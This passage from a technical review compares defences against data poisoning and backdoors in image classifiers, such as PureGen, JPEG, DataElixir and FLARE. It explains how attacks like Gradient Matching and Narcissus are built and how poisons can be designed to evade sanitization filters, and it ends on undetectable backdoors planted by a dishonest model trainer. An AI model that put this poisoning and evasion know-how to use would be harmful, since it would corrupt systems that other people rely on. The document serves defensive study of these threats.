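Shifting $C$ changes $X$ but not the relation $p(x \mid y, c)$, so a model that has learned this relation perfectly is unaffected. An ordinary network receives $A$, $C$ and $X$ as one list with no distinction between their roles, and its accuracy fell drastically as the shift grew. CAMA's accuracy fell much less, and it was also more robust when an attacker could alter $C$ and $X$. When the researchers swapped variables between $C$ and $X$, one swap did little harm, but further swaps made CAMA significantly less robust. This is decent evidence that a correct graph can help, though it comes only from 1,000 simulated records whose graph the researchers had written themselves.

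### The causal experiments in Bhat's thesis

Bhat also builds causal graphs into neural networks, but not to classify images. The simplest model, a structural causal neural network, replaces each equation of the simulated oral exam with a small network and connects these networks only where the graph has arrows. After training on about 10,000 simulated students, it predicted the exam scores of new students about as well as a fully connected network. Its test error was 0.34 when the true equations were linear and 1.67 when they were nonlinear, compared with 0.37 and 1.61 for the fully connected network.

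Those averages leave out the runs that failed to converge. With those runs included, the average error in the linear case was 97.81 (standard deviation 155.95). The graph alone also didn't make the network's internal values match the variables they were named after. When the network was trained only on the final score in the linear case, the node for explanatory ability had an error of 3.90. Training each node on its own recorded values, which is possible only when those variables have been measured, cut this error to 0.0014 but made the predicted scores slightly worse.

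A second model generates counterfactual images, which show what a scene would look like if one causal link were missing. The scenes are simple drawings of a sun, a pendulum and its shadow, in which the sun's position and the pendulum's angle determine the shadow's position and width. An earlier model, CausalVAE, relates its latent variables by $z = A^{\top}z + \epsilon$, where $A$ holds the strengths of the causal links. Because $\epsilon$ can carry all the information about the image, the links may have no effect. Bhat found that deleting one after training had little effect.

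Bhat's version drops $\epsilon$, so the shadow's values depend only on the sun and the pendulum. Deleting the arrow from the sun to the shadow's position then produces images in which the sun moves but the shadow doesn't, which never happens in the training data. Bhat judged the images by eye and describes some of the differences as subtle.

The same method gave less convincing results when Bhat applied it to simulated data on a course meant to raise pupils' achievement, where the results could be checked numerically. Comparing pupils who took the course with those who didn't gave an effect of 0.468, and standard corrections for confounding lowered this to about 0.40. Data generated by the model gave 0.680 before Bhat deleted the arrow from pupils' expectations to their achievement, and 0.240 afterwards. The deletion lowered the estimate, as expected, but left it far below the one from the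 standard corrections.

The third model compares candidate graphs by predicting each variable from its supposed causes. The data are sorted by one variable, and the model trains on three quarters of them and is tested on the remaining extreme quarter. On the pendulum measurements, an ordinary network's error was 0.02 with a random split and 10.27 with the sorted one. With the correct graph built in, the errors were 0.03 and 0.26. This is the thesis's best evidence for causal priors, but it only covers a large shift in data with four measured variables.

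The method was worse at finding the correct graph. Graphs missing a true arrow did clearly worse than the correct one, but graphs with extra arrows did about as well. The test therefore gives little support for leaving any arrow out.

None of these experiments tested an adversarial perturbation or measured an image classifier's accuracy. A further chapter, on flipping and rotating digits inside an autoencoder, did neither and measured reconstruction error instead. The thesis's results on attacks all come from its other half, on purifying poisoned training data.

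### Better generative models without a graph

CAMA's poor accuracy on CIFAR-10 leaves open whether a stronger generative model would have been robust. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested one without a causal graph, a relative of the diffusion model that can compute the probability of an image under each label. It classified 95.04% of clean test images correctly, close to the 95.42% of an ordinary network. PGD at 8/255 then made it misclassify all 216 images they tried. They tried so few because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, but a larger sample would be unlikely to raise the accuracy much above zero.

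The model of Zimmermann and colleagues was not robust, even though it did not misjudge unnatural images, which had seemed an obvious possible cause. Some earlier generative models had given a blend of two photographs a higher probability than either photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that earlier successes on MNIST depended on the distance between two images in pixel space, which is a useful measure of similarity for digits but not for photographs. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) found that it took larger perturbations to fool generative classifiers, but that they could be very confident in their wrong answers.

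A later attempt did much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add random noise $\epsilon$ to the image and have a diffusion model predict that noise once for each possible label. If the label is wrong, the prediction should be slightly worse. Averaging the squared error over many noise samples and noise levels gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\|^2\big)}{\sum_c \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2\big)} ,$$

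leaving out a weight for each noise level. Before this step, their classifier, RDC, adjusts the input to make it more probable under the diffusion model, which is a form of purification. RDC uses no adversarial training and no causal graph.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 as listed in *CausalDiff*, with attacks limited to 8/255.

| Generative classifier | Causal graph? | Clean | Under attack |
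|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | Yes | 32.19% | 3.38% |
| Score-based classifier | No | 95.04% | 0.00% |
| RDC | No | 89.85% | 75.67% |

The last two both apply Bayes' rule to closely related models, so Bayes' rule alone cannot explain a gap of 75 points. Noise is a more likely explanation, because RDC compares the labels on noisy copies of the image, where a change of 8/255 is hard to detect, much as in the purification method of Nie and colleagues.

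The initial adjustment also matters. On CIFAR-100, *CausalDiff* lists 39.06% for the diffusion classifier alone and 53.12% for RDC, which includes this adjustment. The diffusion classifier does seem to have some robustness of its own, but on CIFAR-10 an ordinary classifier scored 71.68% after the same kind of adjustment, only four points below RDC.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a diffusion classifier would be robust if its diffusion model were optimal, meaning that it had the lowest possible loss on both the training and test images. Such a model has in effect memorised the test set. It classifies a perturbed image by its distance from the stored images, and the nearest is normally the clean original with its correct label. A real classifier has no stored copy of the test image, so the theorem doesn't explain the 75.67%.

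Their experiments are more careful than most. They fed gradients of the full procedure into AutoAttack and checked that these gradients varied little between random draws. But they designed the attacks on their own defence, and outside researchers have often broken defences of this type. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes the competitive models on RobustBench as relying on adversarial training, although that leaderboard excludes randomised classifiers such as RDC.

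### Avoiding shortcuts without a graph

Generative classifiers have a stronger record on spurious features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested them on five standard benchmarks where a correlation or the source of the data changes between training and test. The classifiers were diffusion models for images and a small language model for text, and they used no causal graph or information about which features were spurious.

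The generative classifier did best under distribution shift on all five datasets. On pictures of land birds and water birds, its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst was 79.4%, compared with 32.9% for the best ordinary method. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. The gain was smaller for online comments, 61.4% compared with 58.1%, and its overall accuracy there was about ten percentage points lower than that of the ordinary methods.

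Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to the training signal. Once an ordinary classifier gets most birds right from the background, its loss on them is nearly zero, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning. On the comment data, gradients for the majority of examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one, which fits this explanation.

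Generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a category, whether or not they are causal. The researchers showed this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each category. When the true feature varied little within a category, the method almost ignored a spurious feature after 16 examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands. When they made the true feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one, with and without a shift.

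Consistency doesn't protect against an attacker either. If features vary independently within each category, linear discriminant analysis gives feature $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\text{difference between the category means}}{\text{variance within a category}} .$$

In the earlier example, a causal feature of size 0.1 always matches the label and a spurious feature of size 3 matches it 90% of the time. If the causal feature also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, its weight is $0.2/0.0001 = 2{,}000$, while the spurious feature's weight is $4.8/3.24 \approx 1.5$. The classifier therefore relies on the causal feature and stays almost perfectly accurate when the spurious correlation reverses. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can still make it wrong almost every time.

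## How does purification remove poison from training data?

Purification is easier than generative classification because it doesn't require choosing a label. Bhat's thesis first presents PureEBM, which cleans training data with an energy-based model alone, and then extends the method to PureGen.

### Three ways to make a poison

A poisoner has to choose the perturbations $\delta$ by their effect on the weights $\phi$ that the victim's training will produce. Solving this two-level problem directly would mean differentiating through the whole training run. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reports that even MetaPoison, an approximation that looks only a few training steps ahead, takes about as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

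Their own attack, Gradient Matching, is far cheaper. If the attacker could add the target image $x^t$ to the training set with the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, ordinary training would do the rest. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can make correctly labelled pictures push the weights in the same direction. Write $g^t$ for the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and $g^p$ for the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images:

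$$g^t = \nabla_\phi L\big(F(x^t;\phi), y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g^p = \sum_i \nabla_\phi L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\phi), y_i\big).$$

The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and adjusts the perturbations to minimise

$$1 - \frac{g^t \cdot g^p}{\|g^t\|\,\|g^p\|},$$

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The victim then learns the wrong label for the target without ever seeing the target.

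*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) attacks transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network that someone else trained to a small new dataset. The attack perturbs the poisons so that their representations surround that of the target image, with the target near the centre. A classifier that learns to put all the poisons in their own category will probably put the target there too.

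*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker has pictures from only one category of the training set, plus some loosely related public images. The attacker trains a stand-in network on these and uses it to find a single faint pattern that makes pictures look more typical of the category. When a few training pictures carry the pattern, the victim's network learns to treat it as a sign of the category, and the attacker can then add it to any test image. On Tiny-ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images made the network assign 85.81% of test images carrying the pattern to the attacker's category.

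### Learning an energy and following its slope

In PureGen's energy-based version, a network $G_\theta$ computes the energy. Each training update moves its weights $\theta$ against the difference between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first average is over real images and the second is over the model's own samples, so they cancel once the samples resemble real images. Bhat and colleagues ran 150,000 such updates. For each one, they took images from a stored bank of samples, moved them 100 Langevin steps and put them back. To purify CIFAR-10, they trained the model on 70,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, so its training data did not include the images it would clean.

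Purification applies the same Langevin update to each training picture:

$$x_{\tau+1} = x_\tau - \Delta\,\nabla_x G_\theta(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta}\;\epsilon_\tau, \qquad \Delta = 0.01,$$

where $\epsilon_\tau$ is fresh Gaussian noise. After infinitely many steps, the result would be a random natural image with no trace of the perturbation, but also none of the original picture. The method depends on the energy having many valleys. A short run usually stays in the valley where it began, so a horse with faint dog-like perturbations becomes a slightly different horse. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images have clearly higher energies than clean ones and that purification brings their energies down into the normal range.

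### A one-number example

Suppose that an image is a single number $x$, measured from the average of natural images, with energy $x^2/2$. The slope is $x$, so each Langevin step multiplies $x$ by 0.99 and adds noise. Now run a clean copy and a poisoned copy with the same random noise. The noise cancels in the difference, and the gap after $t$ steps is

$$0.99^{\,t}\,\delta .$$

After 150 steps, the perturbation and the image's difference from the average have both shrunk to $0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$ of their original size. A perturbation of 8/255 is now about 1.8/255, but it is as large relative to the image as before.

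Purification therefore helps only if the energy is steeper in the directions that poisoners use than in the directions that carry the image's content. With energy $c\,x^2/2$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 0.01c$. Suppose $c = 0.1$ for broad features such as a dog's outline, which vary a lot between natural images, and $c = 2$ for speckle between neighbouring pixels, which varies little. After 150 steps, the outline keeps 86% of its strength and the speckle only 5%. A perturbation of 8/255 made of pure speckle therefore falls to about 0.4/255, while one shaped like a faint outline would mostly survive.

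### Choosing the number of steps

Bhat and colleagues measured how far poisoned images were from their clean originals and from their poisoned versions during purification. At about 150 Langevin steps, the images became closer to the clean originals than to the poisoned versions. The diffusion version reached this point at about 75 steps. They used these step counts for classifiers trained from scratch against perturbations of 8/255.

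A defender can repeat the measurement by poisoning some clean pictures, but the right number of purification steps depends on the size of the perturbation, which the defender has to guess. Bhat and colleagues also varied the number in practice, using 500 or 1,000 Langevin steps, or 125 diffusion steps, for transfer learning. PureGen therefore needs some tuning, although it needs no information about the type of poison.

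The diffusion version adds noise to a picture for 75 steps and then removes it step by step. With the usual noise schedule, the added noise would have a standard deviation of about 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the largest change the poisoner can make to any value. The noise hides fine perturbations, and as the model removes it, the model fills in plausible detail based on what is still visible.

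A standard diffusion model learns to remove noise at all 1,000 levels, up to pure noise. Purification never uses the noisiest levels, so Bhat and colleagues trained their model on only the first 250. This model can't generate realistic images from scratch, but it restores slightly noisy ones better. Against Narcissus with perturbations of 16/255, clean accuracy after 150 purification steps was 89.60% with the model trained on 250 levels and 86.83% with one trained on all 1,000. The poison success rates were 4.15% and 5.12%, but these varied by more than three points between categories, so only the gain in accuracy is convincing.

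### Purifying only the suspicious images

Purification slightly blurs or redraws every picture, although typically 99% of them were never poisoned. PureGen's filtering variant sorts the training set by energy and purifies only the fraction $k$ with the highest energies. With $k = 0.5$, half of the pictures stay unchanged.

Against Narcissus at 16/255, this raised clean accuracy from 86.16% with ordinary diffusion purification to 90.52%. The poison success rate barely changed (5.21% and 5.74%). Another variant alternates short runs of Langevin and diffusion steps. Both variants needed extensive tuning, and Bhat and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

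### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison includes three simpler defences. EPIC drops training images whose gradients are unlike those of any other image, since poisons tend to be isolated in this way. Friendly noise changes each image by up to 16/255, using optimisation to choose noise that counteracts poisons with little harm to learning. JPEG compression saves each image in the lossy JPEG format.

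PureVQ-GAN, a later purifier from an overlapping team, replaces the many small steps with one pass through a bottleneck. An encoder turns the picture into an 8 by 8 grid of vectors, and each vector $z$ is replaced by the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512:

$$e_q = \arg\min_{e_k} \|z - e_k\|_2 .$$

A decoder then rebuilds the picture, and during training a second network penalises rebuilt pictures that look artificial. A small perturbation usually doesn't change which entry is nearest, so it doesn't affect the output.

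Each cell gives the poison success rate, then clean accuracy. Poisons make up 1% of the training set for Gradient Matching and Narcissus. For Bullseye Polytope, the developer fine-tunes an existing network on a small dataset.

| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.84% | 43.95% / 94.89% | 46% / 89.84% |
| EPIC | 10% / 85.14% | 27.31% / 82.20% | 42% / 81.95% |
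| Friendly noise | 0% / 91.15% | 8.32% / 91.01% | 8% / 87.82% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% / 91.70% | 1.70% / 91.83% | 0% / 90.40% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 2% / 92.73% | 1.78% / 92.94% | 4% / 90.11% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 90.93% | 1.64% / 90.99% | 0% / 91.53% |
| PureGen, energy | 1% / 92.98% | 1.39% / 92.92% | 0% / 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.80% | 1.64% / 94.61% | 0% / 91.43% |

All the purifiers work well here, and so does JPEG. The small differences in poison success mean little. Gradient Matching had 100 targets, so 1% is a single image, and even zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For Narcissus, even a network trained on clean data would sometimes choose the attacker's category by mistake. If it is 93% accurate and spreads its errors evenly, it does this for about 0.8% of images from other categories.

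With friendly noise, Narcissus succeeded on an average of 8.32% of images across ten experiments, one per category, but in the worst category it still succeeded on 71.76%. The worst-category success rate was only 2.50% with PureGen's energy version and 3.83% with JPEG at quality 50.

PureVQ-GAN's clean accuracy of 94.61% is almost that of an undefended network, but several things make it hard to interpret. The purifier was trained on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images that it later cleaned, whereas PureGen's models were trained on other images. Its clean accuracy is also 1.8 points lower in the Gradient Matching test, even though 99% of the training images are clean in both cases. *PUREVQ-GAN* also reports that a typical colour value in a rebuilt image is off by less than 3 on the 0-to-255 scale. This would be surprising, because each image is rebuilt from an 8 by 8 grid with 512 options per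 cell, which holds only 576 bits, while a strong generative model needs about 9,550 bits to describe an image exactly.

### Why does JPEG come so close?

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, ranging from flat to very fine. It then rounds the amount $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat c = q\,\mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

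The steps are generally larger for finer patterns and at lower quality settings. If $q = 20$ and a poisoner adds 6 units of a fine pattern to a patch of smooth sky, the 6 rounds to 0, which removes the pattern.

This is close to what the energy model does in the one-number example. Natural pictures contain little fine detail compared with their broad shapes, so an energy model learns to suppress fine detail strongly. JPEG's designers also chose to suppress fine detail, because people hardly notice the loss.

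The poisons in the comparison seem to be vulnerable to this. Zeng and colleagues report that ordinary Narcissus triggers contain many high-frequency artefacts, and that a simple detector of unusual frequencies finds the triggers easily. When they restricted the trigger to low frequencies, the detector failed. Bhat and colleagues generated their triggers by the ordinary procedure. A comparison on low-frequency triggers would be more informative, because JPEG should do worse on them and a purifier that has learned more about natural images might not.

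Another likely reason is that some of these poisons are fragile. Gradient Matching relies on 500 perturbed images whose gradients add up to one particular direction, and almost any disturbance may spoil the sum. Friendly noise reduces the attack's success rate to 0% without a model of natural images. PureVQ-GAN gets close to zero poison success with only 64 codebook entries, and adding more mainly improves image quality.

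JPEG does need the right quality setting. At quality 85, Narcissus succeeded on 5.76% of images on average and 43.36% in the worst category.

### Other datasets and stronger poisons

Learned purifiers have a clearer advantage on harder tasks. CINIC-10 has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 but more varied images, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 categories. The CIFAR-100 column shows a transfer-learning setting in which the attacker knows the original network and the developer retrains only its last layer. The cells again give poison success and clean accuracy.

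| Defence | CINIC-10, Narcissus | Tiny-ImageNet, Gradient Matching | CIFAR-100, Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.06% / 86.32% | 26% / 65.20% | 98% / 70.09% |
| EPIC | 49.50% / 81.91% | 18% / 60.55% | 63% / 60.86% |
| Friendly noise | 11.17% / 77.53% | 2% / 42.74% | 19% / 60.90% |
| JPEG | 18.89% / 81.06% | 10% / 60.01% | 8% / 50.42% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 4.76% / 79.35% | 0% / 50.50% | 9% / 54.53% |
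| PureGen, energy | 7.73% / 82.37% | 2% / 63.27% | 6% / 64.98% |

The energy version has the best clean accuracy of any defence in all three columns. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 14.6 points higher than JPEG's, and it stops slightly more attacks. The diffusion version generally removes more poison but also more of the image, and that loss matters more when there are many similar categories.

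Bhat and colleagues saved computing time on CINIC-10 and Tiny-ImageNet by reusing the JPEG settings that had worked best on CIFAR-10. A lower quality setting might have narrowed the gap in poison success, but it would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat. This doesn't affect the CIFAR-100 result, because they tried four quality settings on that dataset and none came near the energy version's accuracy.

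The methods also perform differently against stronger Narcissus attacks on CIFAR-10. With triggers of up to 16/255 in 1% of the training set, the poison success rate was 11.85% for JPEG at its best setting, 7.35% for the energy version and 5.21% for the diffusion version. With triggers of 8/255 in 10% of the training set, which is every picture in the attacked category, the energy version did worst. The success rate was 52.48% for the energy version, 16.95% for JPEG and 6.38% for the diffusion version. The energy version's 150 steps probably leave a faint trace of each trigger, which a network can learn when it appears in thousands of pictures. Alternating the energy and diffusion versions gave the best result, 3.75%.

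No method defended well against triggers that were both stronger and more common. The alternating version did best, but the attack still succeeded on 53.79% of images.

### Running time

On one of Google's TPU v3 processors, training a classifier on CIFAR-10 took 3,690 seconds. Purifying the dataset first added 923 seconds with the energy version and 4,181 with the diffusion version, not counting the considerable computation needed to train the purifier. JPEG added no measurable time. Friendly noise was the slowest, at 11,502 seconds including training, and it has to be computed again for each new training task. A purified dataset can be stored and reused, so the purification time per classifier falls as more people train on it.

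*PUREVQ-GAN* reports that its method is more than 50 times as fast as purifiers that take many small steps, but it lists no running times. If a dataset were cleaned only once, the method would save at most about 15 minutes over the energy version. However, the paper's procedure cleans each batch as the classifier trains. Bhat and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, and cleaning the data on every pass would cancel a 50-fold speed advantage.

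### DataElixir: find, then repair

Other defences first try to find the poisoned images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides these into methods that filter out the suspicious images and methods that repair them. Repair keeps more of the data and leaves most clean images unchanged, but it can only help with poisoned images that the detector flags.

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, find poisons by watching whether a picture's predicted label changes as a diffusion model cleans it. Suppose that a backdoor attacker has put a small white square on a picture of a bird and labelled it "airplane". A network trained on the poisoned data also answers "airplane", because of the square. Once the square has gone, the network answers "bird". The procedure is:

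1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Add noise to each picture and remove it, five times over, and keep ten of the nearly clean images from each round.
3. Let the network label all 50 images. If nearly all the labels match the one in the dataset, the picture is probably clean. If nearly all agree on a different label, it is probably poisoned. If the second most common label appears at least five times, the picture is suspicious.
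4. Look for a category with unusually many flagged pictures, whose cleaned versions have an unusually wide mix of labels. This is probably the attacker's category.
5. Replace the flagged pictures in that category with cleaned versions. New labels come from the vote among the 50 images and, for suspicious pictures, from a second network trained on the data already judged clean.

Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of eight backdoor attacks. On average, DataElixir found 97.92% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.27% of the clean ones. The poison success rate fell to 1.51%, and clean accuracy was 93.35%, slightly higher than without the defence. Results on Tiny-ImageNet and a set of face photographs were similar.

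The method works because most of these attacks change the label. In a clean-label attack, a picture of an airplane with a trigger is still an airplane after cleaning, so cleaning gives no reason to change its label. Zhou and colleagues included one clean-label attack and report finding 92.80% of its poisons. But they count a poison as found when its label in the repaired dataset differs from the original, and in this attack the original labels were correct. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested DataElixir on a newer clean-label attack, and the poison success rate on a CIFAR-10 dataset fell only from 98.27% to 78.28%.

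### FLARE: find, then remove

Many detectors assume that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary visual features. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows that this depends on the attack. The assumption holds when the trigger always means "airplane". It fails when the trigger shifts each label to the next category in the list, because the network then has to recognise the object as well as the trigger. It also fails when the attacker gives triggered pictures random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, none of the five earlier detectors tested found more than 35% of the poisoned pictures under either of these last two attacks.

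FLARE looks for traces of the trigger throughout the network instead of only at the end. After training a network on the suspect data, it records the most unusual activation in each channel of every hidden layer, which gives each picture a long list of numbers. It compresses these lists and divides the pictures into two clusters. Poisoned pictures share a trigger, so they should form a tight cluster that holds together over a wide range of densities. If a cluster first appears at density $\lambda_s$ and breaks up at $\lambda_e$, its stability is

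$$\kappa = \lambda_e - \lambda_s ,$$

and FLARE treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. Clean pictures can also form tight groups, one for each category, especially in the last layers. FLARE therefore drops layers from the end until the clean pictures hold together as one loose cluster.

Across 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned images in all but one case, where it found 80.52%. It wrongly flagged at most 0.27% of clean images. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the success rate of most attacks to the level measured on a network trained only on clean data. For two attacks that level was over 50%, because their triggers are strong enough to fool even a clean network, which cleaning the training data can't prevent.

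Removing poisoned pictures can also discard useful data. The clean-label attack in these tests poisoned 10% of the training set, all from one category, which in CIFAR-10 is the entire category. FLARE found every poisoned picture and reduced the attack's success to zero, but clean accuracy was 84.55%, about what one would expect from a network that has never seen one of the ten categories. *SemPurify* (2026) argues against filtering mainly because it loses useful data. Its purifier, like PureGen, treats every picture, so the poisoned ones don't have to be identified first.

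Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope or Narcissus, so their figures can't be compared with PureGen's. The two targeted attacks, Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, would probably be harder for both detectors. Their poisons have correct labels, so DataElixir would detect no change of label, and they share no trigger for FLARE to detect.

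## When does cleaning the training data fail?

The attackers in PureGen's main comparison made their poisons by standard methods, without a purifier in mind. The low success rates therefore show that purification disrupts existing poisons, but leave open whether someone could make a poison that survives it.

### Poisons designed to survive cleaning

Filtering can fail when attackers design their poisoned data to evade it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that discard unusual training examples, such as those far from their category's average or from their nearest neighbours. None of the existing attacks it tried got past the filters, but three new attacks that took the filters into account each got past a broad range of them. With 3% poisoned data, a spam detector's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review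 classifier's rose from 12% to 29%.

The poisoned examples did not look unusual individually. A filter that flags isolated examples misses a tight group of poisons because each has close neighbours. A penalty on large weights, which limits the influence of any one example, could even increase the damage because it made the classifier less able to fit the few poisons.

These were linear classifiers, and the attackers knew the clean training data and the test set. Purifiers are also harder to evade in one respect, because a poison has to look normal and still work after the purifier redraws it. Because of these differences, the error rates don't apply to purifiers, though the lesson about testing still does.

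In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a training-data purifier against an adaptive attack. The attacks they studied perturb every training image so that the network does badly on ordinary test images. ECLIPSE adds noise to each image and removes it with a diffusion model trained on clean images amounting to only 4% of CIFAR-10. It then turns a random 40% of the images grey and adds a little more noise. Under the adaptive attack, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 25.93% without a defence and 82.62% with ECLIPSE, close to the method's average of 83.69% over all nine attacks.

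This result is weak evidence that ECLIPSE is robust. The attack targeted a stand-in classifier built from the diffusion model's network, together with the grey and noise steps, rather than the full denoising process. Adversarial training scored 82.76% against the same attack, and JPEG compression scored 80.98%. An attack tailored to ECLIPSE should have hurt it more than it hurt defences the attacker had ignored.

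The tests with ordinary poisons show a clearer weakness, which is that diffusion purification works much less well against smooth patterns than fine-grained ones. Used alone, it restored accuracy to at least 83.98% against three poisons with fine-grained patterns. Against three with smooth patterns, accuracy reached only 27.45%, 35.74% and 39.93%, up from 17.58%, 27.34% and 24.48% with no defence. This resembles the one-number example of Langevin purification, in which a perturbation shaped like a faint outline mostly survived.

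Wang and colleagues prove for poisons what Nie and colleagues proved for perturbed test images, that added noise makes them more like clean ones. But how fast the difference shrinks depends on the poison. Suppose that images vary in some direction with variance $v$, following a bell curve, and that a poison shifts them all by $\delta$. After adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

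$$\frac{\delta^2}{2(v+\sigma^2)},$$

so a fraction $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of the original divergence remains. In the earlier example, broad outlines had a variance of 10 and speckle a variance of 0.5. Noise with variance 1 leaves 91% of the divergence for a poison shaped like an outline and 33% for one made of speckle.

The full ECLIPSE method scored above 82% against all three smooth poisons, largely because of the grey step. That step works because these poisons lie mainly in the colours, so it too relies on an assumption about the attacker. Wang and colleagues also concede that ECLIPSE is less effective against perturbations with no size limit.

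### Purifiers that learn from poisoned images

If a purifier's own training images contain a trigger, the purifier may learn to leave it in place. Bhat tested an extreme case by adding Narcissus triggers to every image in the purifier's training set, with a different trigger for each category.

Poisoning the purifier hardly mattered when the attack on the classifier used triggers of 8/255. The average poison success rate never exceeded 2.62%, and that maximum came from a purifier trained on clean images. In a transfer-learning test, though, poisoning the energy-based purifier raised the success rate in the worst category from 5.98% to 16.04%.

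Triggers of 16/255 gave the following results. Each cell lists average poison success, poison success in the worst category, and clean accuracy.

| Triggers in the purifier's training images | Energy version | Diffusion version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.73% / 23.05% / 88.21% | 4.61% / 12.86% / 90.31% |
| 8/255 | 5.35% / 12.05% / 87.60% | 4.79% / 10.53% / 85.24% |
| 16/255 | 17.73% / 44.15% / 85.58% | 2.90% / 6.11% / 83.74% |

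The energy version failed when its training images contained triggers as strong as those it had to remove, probably because images with the trigger then also have low energy, so moving an image towards lower energy no longer removes the trigger. The diffusion version stopped more of the attack after learning from poisoned images, but its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points, so it may have been removing more of everything in the images, not just the trigger.

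Bhat considers it unlikely that an attacker could reach the training data of both the purifier and the classifier. This seems optimistic if both datasets come from the web. But a defender can avoid the problem by training the purifier on trustworthy images, even of unrelated things. Bhat trained purifiers on several other collections, including flowers and faces, and used them to clean CIFAR-10. These purifiers stopped the poison about as well as the best earlier defences, or better. The energy-based purifiers reduced clean accuracy only a little, and the diffusion purifiers reduced it more.

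### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

A clean purifier still needs some way to tell a poison from the rest of the image. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can do this without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. The hat worked as a backdoor trigger, even though a cat in a hat is a plausible picture and its label is correct.

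An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make ordinary ImageNet networks answer "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers can similarly make CIFAR-10 networks answer "deer". By most definitions these would count as backdoors, although nobody planted them. Finding a trigger is then the same problem as finding any other spurious feature, such as the pasture behind a cow.

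Every defence must therefore make assumptions that an attacker can try to violate. Some detectors, such as FLARE, assume that poisoned and clean images separate in a network's representation, but Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack designed to prevent this. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones. Purifiers assume that the poison looks less natural than the image beneath it. This is reasonable for perturbations of 8/255, but not for a trigger that is an ordinary object, such as a hat, because a purifier that removed hats would also have to remove other ordinary things, such as collars and grass.

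Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average performance on examples with that feature when $k$ other such examples are in the training set. The feature's strength is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the gain from one more example. A small red square that always means "airplane" is strong by this measure, because a few examples are enough to learn it. Grass is weak.

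The detector built on this idea removes the images that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a variety of standard backdoor attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature by pointing out that otherwise some natural feature would make an even better trigger, so there would be no reason to single out the planted one. This argument is less convincing when the attacker wants a particular mistake, because a natural feature that makes networks see tennis balls doesn't help someone who wants a stop sign misread.

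### Backdoors that do not come from the data

Cleaning the training data doesn't help if whoever trains the model is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly train it to approve any application that contains a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

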